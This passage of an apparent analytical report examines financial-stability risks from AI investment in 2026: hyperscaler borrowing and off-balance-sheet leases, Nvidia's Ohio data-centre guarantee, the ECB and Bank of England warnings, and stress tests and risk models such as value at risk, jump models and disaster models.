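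Fear of catastrophe can also affect prices through politics. After the midterms, Senator Bernie Sanders argued for a moratorium on data centres, citing the environment, jobs and "humanity's future". If enough voters share his concern about humanity's future, new rules could cost AI companies money even if investors think the danger is imaginary. But electricity demand and environmental damage were at least as prominent in the November debate, so the fall on 5 November is also poor evidence of how markets price the risk of extinction.

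### Who has borrowed, and how much

The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, used to pay for new buildings and chips out of their profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta invested more cash than their operations generated. They have to borrow the difference, use up savings or persuade other companies to build the data centres.

Estimates of their borrowing vary because they count different things:

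| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Over $200 billion | Hyperscalers' bonds sold on the American market in 2026, up to the European Central Bank's November review |
| Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds worldwide, as the Bank of England expects for the whole of 2026 |
| About $450 billion | All AI-linked borrowing worldwide, according to the Bank of England in September |
| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments together, according to the Bank of England |
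| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet commitments alone at the end of June, according to the European Central Bank |

World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the $305 billion is more than twice the amount for 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dünya's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* gives the wider September figure. The two estimates of $4 trillion are hard to reconcile if they cover the same companies, because the European Central Bank's leaves out ordinary debt. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that the commitments are considerably larger than the debts in the companies' accounts. The central banks may have counted different companies or different kinds of commitments, which shows how hard these obligations are to measure.

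An off-balance-sheet commitment is a lease, guarantee or purchase promise that a company does not record as debt. If a cloud company signs a 20-year lease in 2026 at $1 billion a year, starting in 2028, it has promised $20 billion, but its accounts show no debt until the lease begins. They will then show about $11.5 billion at an interest rate of 6%, because most of the payments are years away. Counting only recorded debt therefore leaves out such promises, but adding them up at face value overstates their weight compared with bonds.

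Special-purpose companies owe part of the debt. Investors set up such a company to borrow money, buy a data centre or chips, and rent them to a technology company. The lenders can claim those assets and the rent, but not the rest of the tenant's business unless the tenant has given a guarantee. The technology company keeps the loan out of its accounts, which helps its credit rating. In November SpaceX used an off-balance-sheet deal to raise $32 billion for access to chips, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

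The European Central Bank found that much of the debt used to buy chips will last longer than the chips are useful. If a company buys $10 billion of chips with a ten-year loan and repays $1 billion a year, it still owes $5 billion after five years. If new chips have made the old ones obsolete by then, lenders have almost nothing of value to seize.

### When the supplier provides the money

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. The value of its stakes in private companies rose to $47.9 billion in one year, according to JM Financial. Nvidia has also agreed with six large investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up platforms that would raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, though it says the plans still depend on final agreements.

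Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15%* reports that Nvidia kept about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products in the quarter to July. At that margin, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, and Nvidia records a gross profit of $7.5 billion. If the AI company later fails and the stake becomes worthless, Nvidia is $2.5 billion poorer than if it had done nothing, even though it reported a profit on the sale.

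The cash loss is fairly small. The greater danger is that Nvidia, its suppliers and their lenders mistake such sales for outside demand and build too much. So far the investments can't account for most of Nvidia's sales. Even if the companies in which it holds $47.9 billion of stakes had spent that much on its chips, the total would be less than half of its $115.8 billion revenue in the three months to October. Guarantees could support far more spending, because Nvidia pays nothing unless a company it has backed fails to pay.

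### After one missed lease payment

Nvidia's largest known guarantee is for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own the campus, and OpenAI has agreed to lease it for 20 years. Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion in case OpenAI doesn't pay, and the site will use only Nvidia chips. The financing will include shareholders' money, probably along with project loans and perhaps bonds, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026).

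Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that if OpenAI stops paying, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent, and then try to sell the site. Nvidia pays if the owner still ends up with less than a guaranteed minimum. Nvidia can also take over the lease itself. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* that OpenAI has promised to repay whatever the guarantee costs Nvidia.

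Dina emphasises that the guarantee protects the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes it as covering defined parts of the lease and power payments as well as a minimum value. Lenders mainly need to know how much money they would receive after a default, so the difference matters less to them than to lawyers.

A smaller, imaginary data centre shows who loses. It costs $10 billion, of which lenders provide $8 billion at 7% and the owner $2 billion. A chip maker guarantees a minimum value of $7 billion. The AI company that rents the building misses a payment. The owner still owes $560 million a year in interest, so a reserve of $300 million lasts about six months. After that it has to find a new tenant or sell:

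| What the site is worth to someone else | Chip maker pays | Lenders receive | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Nothing | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| $8 billion | Nothing | $8 billion | Nothing |
| $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $4 billion | $7 billion | Nothing |

If many companies want AI computing power, the tenant's failure hardly matters, because another company will take the building. If demand has collapsed, the guarantee cuts the lenders' loss from $5 billion to $1 billion. The chip maker pays the other $4 billion and can then ask the failed tenant to repay it, but will probably recover little.

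The chip maker has to pay most when its own sales are falling, because weak demand for AI reduces both chip orders and the value of data centres. Nvidia could currently afford the maximum payment under its guarantee, $105 billion, which is less than one quarter's revenue. Losing OpenAI as a customer would hurt it more, since Nvidia estimates that OpenAI's existing and possible commitments could bring it roughly $600 billion of sales through 2030, almost six times that payment.

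A default could also hurt data centres whose tenants pay on time. The Bank of England warned that stress at one company can affect the terms on which lenders finance similar projects. Suppose lenders who used to lend 80% of a site's value will now lend only 60%. The owner of another $10 billion data centre, with $8 billion of debt to refinance, can borrow only $6 billion. It must find the other $2 billion elsewhere or default, even though it has never missed a payment.

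None of this can happen in Ohio until the guarantee takes effect, in stages between 2028 and 2030, as each building enters service. The guarantee can end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating. Until the buildings enter service, the more immediate danger is that lenders refuse to finance their construction.

### The central banks' findings in November

The European Central Bank published its *Financial Stability Review* on 18 November, between the midterm sell-off and the falls of 19 and 20 November. It warned that a change of mood about AI could spread losses from shares to bonds. The hyperscalers' credit spreads had already widened relative to those of other companies with the same ratings, especially on long bonds, which may mean investors consider the ratings too generous. On 16 November the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, had said that problems with AI, government debt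 and investment funds could occur at the same time, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*.

Euro area banks have little direct exposure. In June they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. The companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of this, so the banks' exposure could grow just when the companies can no longer borrow elsewhere. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the European Central Bank still judged the banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks and was more concerned about other financial firms.

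The Bank of England published its report on 26 November, after the worst days of the sell-off. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it more likely that stress in one place will spread to another. But it found that spillovers to other markets had so far been limited, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. In July the Bank had seen little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other businesses or governments, but by November it thought their borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates around the world.

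Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds that often invest borrowed money, had greatly increased their debts to buy shares. Some of them reduced those debts in November, and their sales made the falls larger. The Bank had warned about this channel, among others, in July. Like an indebted private credit fund, a hedge fund may have to sell after a loss to restore its ratio of debt to its own money. If a fund has 300 of shares and 200 of debt, a 10% fall in prices leaves it with 270 of shares, and it must sell 60, more than a fifth of them.

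| Channel | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Hedge funds sell shares to reduce their debts | Yes, and it made the falls larger |
| AI companies pay more to borrow | To some extent: spreads widened, and some private credit funds became choosier |
| Weaker AI companies struggle to raise money | An early sign: OpenAI's November funding round was smaller and cheaper |
| Investors sell government bonds to cover losses on shares | Not on a large scale |
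| Banks suffer large losses on AI loans | No sign of it in the central banks' findings |
| Missed rent causes data-centre owners to default | Not among the causes of the falls |

The Bank thinks that a more severe shock could force international investors to sell government bonds. In July it had already estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut British output by up to 2.2% (LBC, *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*, 2026). Yet on the day of its November warning it also announced plans to reduce the capital that British banks must hold, evidently believing that they could cope with such a shock while holding less capital. Katharine Braddick, a deputy governor, said that resilience to a change of mood about AI was "a very live part of our supervision" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

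The limited spillovers are only moderately reassuring. The main share indexes had fallen just 4% to 6% over three months, so investors outside the AI industry had lost fairly little. The autumn falls also tested shareholders much more than borrowers, and shareholders absorb losses more easily than lenders do. A pension fund whose Nvidia shares halve in value is poorer but hasn't defaulted on anything. If a data-centre owner loses half its rent, it may not be able to pay its lenders, who may have borrowed from others in turn.

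### Strong earnings and scarce funding

AI's main suppliers are very profitable, unlike many of the companies whose shares crashed after the internet boom of the late 1990s, which had never made a profit. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year and exceeded the company's own forecast by $7.8 billion. Revenue at SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, more than quadrupled. Analysts kept raising their profit forecasts while the shares fell. By late November Nvidia traded at about 13 times its expected yearly earnings, whereas Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, traded at more than a hundred times its earnings in early 2000.

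These facts make it unlikely that investors were buying on hype alone, but they are weaker evidence that Nvidia's profits will last. If investors want a return of 10% a year and the company pays out everything it earns, a price of 13 times earnings implies growth of only about 2.3% a year. Investors therefore expected growth to slow abruptly, or profits to fall before growing again. If they are right, the shares look cheap only because current profits are unusually high.

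Cisco also had strong earnings until its customers ran out of money. In the quarter to October 2000, its sales were about two-thirds higher than a year earlier. Two quarters later, they fell 30% from the previous quarter. Equipment makers had lent to young telephone companies. When those companies could no longer borrow elsewhere, they stopped ordering, and many went bankrupt. JM Financial sees a similar danger in AI if outside investors stop funding the weaker customers, and it describes OpenAI's cheaper funding round as the first sign.

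Suppliers' profits depend partly on money their customers borrow, so a halt in lending can hurt suppliers before their customers' earnings fall. Suppose a cloud company receives 100 in cash from its operations and borrows another 20 to invest 120. Its suppliers expect it to invest 28% more next year, or about 154. If lenders stop lending, it can invest only 100. The suppliers then receive 35% less than they had planned for, even though the cloud company's own customers are paying as before.

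Unlike the telephone companies of 2000, the largest cloud companies have profitable businesses apart from AI and can cut investment without going bankrupt, so their bondholders are much safer than the suppliers' shareholders. Cutting investment would even improve their cash flow, as Luria argued in September, though they would still owe rent on leases they had already signed.

AI developers and companies that rent out computing power have fewer financial resources to fall back on. Many still need to raise money to meet their commitments, so strong results at Nvidia do little to protect their lenders. In the worst case, some of Nvidia's revenue comes from money that those same lenders provided.

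The next important evidence should come in late January 2027, when the large American cloud companies announce their investment plans. Forecasters expect the biggest four to spend a combined total of about $730 billion in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027. If the companies kept spending at the 2026 level, they would spend $205 billion less in 2027 than forecast, even if no borrower had missed a payment.

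## Stress tests and risk models for sudden losses

The falls of autumn 2026 were too small to show how much a crash in AI shares would harm the wider economy. Central banks try to estimate this with stress tests, in which they assume a hypothetical severe event and calculate its effects on banks, markets and output.

### A 45% fall in American shares

In the Bank of England's July 2026 scenario, investors decide AI will be less productive and profitable than they had hoped. American shares fall 45% over six quarters, corporate credit spreads widen by 350 basis points and the dollar stays weak. British output ends up as much as 2.2 percentage points lower.

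A 45% fall in the S&P 500 would be a much bigger shock than the one in the autumn, when the index lost about 8% from its peak. AI companies make up roughly half of the index, so a 45% fall could mean that AI shares lose 70% and all other shares lose 20%.

Wider credit spreads cause about half of the damage to output, or 1.1 points, and lower share prices cause about 0.8 points. Credit has a large effect because wider spreads raise borrowing costs even for companies that have nothing to do with AI. A manufacturer refinancing £100 million of debt would pay £3.5 million more a year if its spread widened by the full 350 basis points, and it might cancel a new factory.

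The Bank concluded that British banks could withstand all this because they had already passed a harsher test. In the 2025 stress test, the economy shrank by 5% and unemployment doubled, according to MyJoyOnline.

The scenario leaves out several things that could make it worse. It assumes that American and British government bonds keep trading normally, and the Bank concedes that the consequences could be more serious if they did not. The analysis also omits AI's effects on jobs, so it covers disappointment risk but very little displacement risk. The estimate may date quickly too, because a fall in the shares of the five largest hyperscalers will worry lenders more as those companies borrow more. They owed 3% of the outstanding dollar bonds of companies with good credit ratings at the end of 2025, but issued over 15% of the new bonds between January and early May 2026.

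### A recession in which AI also disappoints

The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) starts from a different event. Global trade breaks up, energy prices soar and computer hardware becomes scarce. AI worsens the recession but does not cause it.

| | AI share scenario | Private-markets scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Investors expect less from AI | Trade and supply chains break down |
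| American shares | Fall 45% over six quarters | Fall about 35% in the first year |
| British output | Up to 2.2 points lower | Falls 4% |
| AI's part | Lower expected profits cause the crash | Software companies lose value and AI progress slows |
| Who does the calculation | The Bank's staff | 46 financial firms, then the Bank |

In the private-markets scenario, investors mark down software companies they think AI could replace. Costly energy and scarce hardware also delay new models and the productivity gains people expected from them. British technology companies lose 20% of their revenue and half their share value within two years. Risky companies pay about 18% a year to borrow in sterling.

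The customer-service software company from earlier sections would not survive this without help. If it lost 20% of its revenue, its profit before interest would drop from $60 million to $28 million, and refinancing its $500 million of debt at 18% would cost $90 million a year in interest.

The Bank of England asks the 46 firms how they would respond, adds up the answers, discusses the interim results with them and lets them revise their answers in a second round. The second round matters because firms' plans may be incompatible. For example, a private credit fund may plan to borrow from its bank in a crisis while the bank plans to lend less to such funds. In the Bank's first exercise of this kind, about 50 firms faced a hypothetical two-week market shock that included a hedge fund default. Banks said they would demand more collateral and lend for shorter periods, which would have made it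 harder for others to cope.

The Bank of England will publish its final report on private markets in 2027. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the exercise after that, but officials have not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The International Monetary Fund warned in January 2026 that markets could fall sharply if AI's productivity gains disappoint, as Central Banking's *Tech-driven global growth vulnerable to shocks, IMF warns* reports.

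### A cyberattack during a crash

The Bank studies AI-assisted cyberattacks separately from falls in AI shares. Its July report describes three possible futures:

- In the best one, financial firms use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software faster than attackers can exploit them.
- In the middle one, large firms defend themselves well, but an attack on a shared supplier or a telephone network disables several of them at once.
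- In the worst one, attackers quickly obtain the most capable models, unrepaired weaknesses pile up, and the disruption spreads to payments, trading and settlement.

Even in the best-case scenario, outages become more common because rushed software fixes cause errors. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month of 2026, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank that has to install fixes at that pace has less time to test them.

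Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that a test in 2027 will include an attack that uses frontier AI. An exercise in December 2026 covers several simultaneous incidents. The Bank has warned that AI-assisted attacks could coincide with other shocks and amplify them, but none of its published scenarios combines such an attack with a fall in AI shares.

A fall in AI shares combined with an attack on the settlement system could be much worse than the two events separately. Suppose a fund has lost money on AI shares and must pay its broker £10 million by noon tomorrow. It has plenty of government bonds to sell, but if an attack has shut down the settlement system for two days, the fund defaults anyway, and the broker may then be unable to pay somebody else.

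A severe cyberattack and a market crash are more likely to happen in the same year than their separate probabilities suggest. If each has a 1% chance in a given year and they are unrelated, both will happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But a severe attack that used AI could itself make AI shares crash, since governments might respond by restricting the technology. If one severe attack in five caused a crash this way, both would happen in the same year about once in 500 years.

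### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and funds also measure risk with statistical models, usually fitted to past returns. The best-known measure is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. Expected shortfall is the average loss when losses exceed that threshold.

Suppose an AI share fund's yearly returns in ordinary times are normally distributed, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%. There is also a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster in which the fund loses 60%.

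The 99% value at risk is the loss exceeded only in the worst 1% of outcomes. The disaster, a 60% loss, makes up half of that 1%, and the worst ordinary years make up the rest. Ordinary returns average 5% with a standard deviation of 15%. They have about a 0.5% chance of falling more than 2.57 standard deviations below average, or below about −33.6% (5 − 2.57 × 15), so the value at risk is about 33.6%. Ordinary years beyond that point have an average loss of 38.4%. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst 1% of outcomes, is therefore the average of 60% and 38.4%, or 49.2%.

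| Disaster | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 35.0% |
| 0.5% chance of losing 60% | 33.6% | 49.2% |
| 0.5% chance of losing 90% | 33.6% | 64.2% |

When the disaster gets worse, expected shortfall rises by 15 points, but value at risk does not change, because it depends on how often losses pass the threshold and not on how far past it they go.

Value at risk can also jump after a small change in the estimated probability of a loss. It is 41% if the chance of the 60% loss is 0.9%, but 60% if the chance is 1.1%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster precisely enough to know whether it is above or below 1%.

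A manager whose bonus depends on keeping value at risk low has an incentive to take risks that rarely cause losses but cause large ones when they do. Suppose the fund sells insurance against the disaster. It earns an extra 1% in ordinary years, but its loss in the disaster rises from 60% to 90%. Its value at risk falls to 32.6%, so the fund looks safer, even though its expected shortfall rises to 63.7%. A company that guarantees somebody else's data-centre lease takes on a similar risk, since it pays nothing unless the tenant fails.

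International rules for banks' trading risks have been replacing value at risk with expected shortfall for reasons like these. The change does not help if the data contain no disaster. If a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% probability that none happens in 20 years. A model fitted to 20 years without a disaster would probably produce the first row of the table, whichever measure the fund used.

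### Jumps

A bell curve fitted to ordinary days makes large sudden moves look almost impossible. If a share's returns have a yearly standard deviation of 50%, their daily standard deviation is about 3.1%. The bell curve then implies that a 17% fall in one day, like Nvidia's after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, would happen about once in 120,000 years.

In 1976 the economist Robert Merton proposed a model in which a share price usually moves in small random steps but occasionally jumps. The model specifies how often jumps happen on average and how large they tend to be. To price an option, Merton calculated its value for no jumps, one jump, two jumps and so on, then averaged these values, weighting each by the probability of that number of jumps.

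Plans to limit losses by selling as a price falls can fail if the price drops suddenly. An investor who plans to sell a share if it falls from 100 to 90 will get only 83 if the price drops straight to 83. A lender who holds shares worth 110 against a loan of 100, and expects to sell them before their value falls below the loan, can be caught out in the same way.

Merton assumed that jumps in share prices come from news about a single company, such as a lawsuit against one AI developer, so diversified investors need no extra return for bearing them. That assumption does not fit 5 November 2026, when chip shares as a group fell about 12%. Investors can't diversify away a jump like that by owning the whole industry, so a model that uses Merton's assumption would price protection against an AI crash too low.

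The model also needs an estimate of how often jumps occur. If an analyst has seen two large AI-related jumps in four years, the usual 95% confidence range for their frequency runs from about one every 17 years to almost two a year. Adding more daily data from the same four years barely narrows this range.

### Disasters missing from the record

Merton's model describes the price of a share, and Thomas Rietz (1988) applied a similar idea to the whole economy. American shares had historically earned far more than safe bills, a larger gap than standard models could explain. Rietz suggested that investors feared an economic collapse so rare that American history hardly contained one.

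Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, who had identified the puzzle, replied that this required extreme assumptions. One of Rietz's examples needed a 1% yearly chance of a 25% drop in consumption, but the worst American drop in a century had been 8.8%. Barro later answered this objection by counting 60 collapses across 35 countries, rather than looking only at the United States. Mehra and Prescott's other objection is harder to answer. They argued that the fear of nuclear war must have risen and fallen over the decades, but real interest rates had not moved with it as the theory predicted.

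Disaster models offer another explanation for the fall in bond yields around AI model releases. If the disaster is as severe as Barro's average collapse, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly disaster risk lowers the safe real rate by about 0.3 points. The average release lowered distant real rates by about 0.1 points, so a 0.03-point rise in the risk would be enough to explain the fall. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about one percentage point of extra yearly risk, which is large but less implausible than the changes in growth or extinction risk that Andrews and Farboodi calculated. However, long-term real yields rose by 1.7 points between May 2023 and December 2026, so if investors did become more afraid of such a collapse, other influences on yields were stronger.

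Barro's data can't be used to estimate the size of the AI risk, because the collapses in it came mainly from wars, depressions and financial crises. The models can show how fear of an AI disaster would affect prices, but the probability of such a disaster has to come from another source.

Economists call it a peso problem when investors fear an event that does not occur in the data. Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the dollar in 1954. For years, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, which looked like an investor mistake while the exchange rate held. In August 1976 the government floated the peso, which lost more than a third of its value.

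Studies of AI shares may have the same problem. If investors think there is a 2% chance each year that these shares will lose 60%, they will want about 1.2 percentage points of extra return in ordinary years to make up for it. There would be a 92% chance of no such crash in the four years after ChatGPT's release, in which case a researcher would see high returns without the losses that justify them.

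The peso problem could explain a small part of the 37% a year in extra returns that Borri and colleagues found, but not all of it. For crash risk alone to justify that much, the shares would need a 27% chance every year of becoming worthless. The peso problem is therefore a better reason to doubt small differences in returns than very large ones.

### When nobody knows the probability

An analyst using a jump model assumes that the average frequency of jumps is known, even though the timing of the next one is not. With an AI catastrophe, the frequency is also unknown, as if someone had to bet on dice without knowing how many sides they have. The economist Frank Knight called the first case risk and the second uncertainty.

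Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of an AI disaster is either 0.1% or 2%, and considers both equally likely. For a one-year policy, the expected claim is the same as with a known chance of 1.05%. The difference appears when news arrives:

| What happens | The insurer's new estimate | If the chance were known to be 1.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Four years without a disaster | 1.01% | 1.05% |
| A disaster in the first year | 1.91% | 1.05% |

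The insurer learns almost nothing about the probability of a disaster from quiet years, but it nearly doubles its estimate after a single disaster. Insurers that reason this way will all raise their premiums at the same time. Uncertainty about the probability can therefore cause a large repricing, even of assets that the disaster did not damage.

In work on climate change, Martin Weitzman (2009) showed that when people have only limited data on how bad things could get, the expected value of having something to live on in the future can become infinite. He called this the dismal theorem.

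The reason is that extra consumption becomes very valuable to people who have almost nothing. With the risk aversion γ at 2, cutting consumption to a tenth makes one more unit worth 100 times as much. Suppose each further tenfold drop in consumption is ten times less likely:

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of one more unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
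| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Each row contributes ten times as much as the row above, so the total grows without limit as more rows are added. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has now to guarantee a little more later. If each drop were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the contributions would shrink and the total would be finite. Weitzman argued that scarce data can't rule out contributions that keep growing.

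William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the chance of disaster shrinks slowly enough as disasters get worse, and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true, since they accept small risks of death to save a few minutes on a journey. If consumption can't fall below a hundredth of today's level, the table stops at the second row and the total is 1.1.

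Nordhaus is right that an infinite answer doesn't help anyone choose between policies. But a weaker version of Weitzman's concern still holds. Lowering the limit from a hundredth to a thousandth raises the total tenfold, to 11.1, and no data can show which limit is correct. If someone reports one precise figure for the expected cost of an AI catastrophe, their choice of assumptions probably determined it.

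Weitzman listed runaway computer systems among the other dangers to which his argument might apply. The argument fits an AI disaster that leaves survivors destitute better than it fits extinction, because the stochastic discount factor is zero after extinction. It also doesn't describe how bond investors behave. If they reasoned this way and trusted the government to pay, they would buy a safe bond at almost any price, and long-term real yields would be far below zero instead of above 3%.

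### When everyone sells at the same limit

All these models treat a crash as something that happens to investors. Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin (2003) called this exogenous risk, as at a roulette table, where the bets don't affect the wheel. In financial markets much of the risk is endogenous, meaning that investors create it by reacting to prices and to one another. Danielsson and Shin compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, which made the bridge sway more, until thousands of people were walking in time.

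The stock market crash of 1987 is the standard example. Many American pension funds had bought "portfolio insurance", which used a computer formula to determine how many shares to sell as prices fell. The method works if one fund uses it and others are willing to buy. By the evening of Friday 16 October, after three days of falls, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion of shares under their formulas, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they tried to sell much of the rest, other investors knew it, and the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day.

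Portfolio insurance was probably not the only cause of the October 1987 crash. Richard Roll showed that shares fell that month in all the major markets he studied, including many where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. The crash is better evidence that a shared formula can make a fall in prices worse than that it can start one.

A short calculation shows how the damage grows. Suppose every 1% fall in prices leads to sales that push prices down by another k%. The total fall is then

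total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

If one fund in a large market follows the rule, k might be 0.05, and an initial fall of 5% grows to 5.3%. If ten such funds follow it, k is 0.5 and the total fall is 10%. With sixteen funds, k is 0.8 and the total fall is 25%. Each fund's model may have fitted past data well, but fewer funds were using the rule in the period those data cover.

The speed of a sell-off matters as much as its size. In autumn 2022, the British government bond market broke down as pension funds and insurers sold their holdings, and the Bank of England stepped in. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as many of these bonds as the pension funds and insurers had sold before the Bank's intervention, but the market kept working. According to the Bank, one reason is that the 2022 sales came within a single week, whereas the hedge funds spread theirs over a month and other investors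 were willing to buy.

The Bank's AI scenario assumes that government bond markets keep working, but a sharp fall in share prices could disrupt them. Many hedge funds own both shares and government bonds. If American shares fell 45%, those funds might all have to sell bonds within the same few days to cover their losses.

Many traders could again end up following the same formula because of AI. If funds let AI agents trade for them, and most of the agents run on models from a few suppliers, the agents may all sell on the same news. So far, trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for research, programming and monitoring. The Bank and its partners are testing language models as fund managers in a simulated market. Before the models manage much real money, the tests should show whether they tend to copy one another. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in June that the Bank's frameworks "were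 not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Cyprus Mail.

### What climate stress tests taught

Past data contain no AI catastrophe, so regulators have to rely on scenarios, as they already have for climate change. In 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to work through three 30-year scenarios. Governments acted early in the first, waited until 2031 and then acted abruptly in the second, and did nothing more in the third, where temperatures kept rising. The results suggested that climate costs would reduce the firms' yearly profits by about 10–15% on average.

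Such a small figure is reassuring only if the scenarios were severe enough. When the European Central Bank ran its own test in 2022, 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion. The central bank said this was far too low, partly because its scenarios included no general recession and the figures covered only about a third of the banks' relevant lending. An AI scenario that covered only technology companies would have the same weakness. The July 2026 scenario avoids this by including wider credit spreads for all companies.

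Climate scenarios also showed how much results can depend on a single estimate. In 2024 an international network of central banks adopted much higher estimates of the economic damage from warming, based on a paper in the journal *Nature*. The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan strongly affected the result. No comparable data set exists for AI. Regulators can still publish how stress test results change when shares fall by 30%, 45% or 60%, so that readers don't mistake one assumption for a forecast.

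The Bank now has fewer people working on climate. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, defended this in July by saying that staff have to follow the relative risks and that AI "has come up the league table very rapidly", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Much of what the climate team learned should be useful to colleagues working on AI, since both groups have to estimate losses that have not happened yet.

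### Working backwards from failure

In an ordinary stress test, a firm starts with an event and calculates the loss, but in a reverse stress test it starts with a loss that would ruin it and works out what could cause that loss. This makes it harder for managers to choose a scenario they already know the firm will survive.

An imaginary bank would fall below its minimum capital if it lost £15 billion. It has lent £20 billion to data centres, £60 billion to private credit funds and £10 billion to software companies. If it lost 50% of the data centre loans (£10 billion), 5% of the private credit loans (£3 billion) and 20% of the software loans (£2 billion), its losses would reach that £15 billion.

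The bank then looks for an event that could cause all three losses together. A collapse in demand for AI would ruin the data centres but benefit software companies. A sudden advance in AI would do the opposite. A price war among AI developers could hurt both data centres and software companies, because cheap AI would take software companies' customers and leave the developers unable to pay the data centres' rent. The private credit funds, which lend to both groups, would also lose money. A bank that tested only for an AI crash and an AI boom would miss this risk.

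The method still depends on people knowing what the bank has lent and to whom, which is difficult when borrowers keep leases and guarantees out of their accounts. People also have to think of scenarios such as the price war. Asking outsiders helps, because an AI engineer, an insurer and a bond trader will imagine different ones.

A bank can prepare for a loss without predicting its cause. The Bank of England's scenarios in the summer of 2026 began with disappointing AI profits and a breakdown in trade. In November, chip shares fell after an election, and Nvidia's fell again when its chief executive resigned. A bank that had already tested whether it could survive a 40% fall in chip shares would have been ready for both falls without foreseeing either event.
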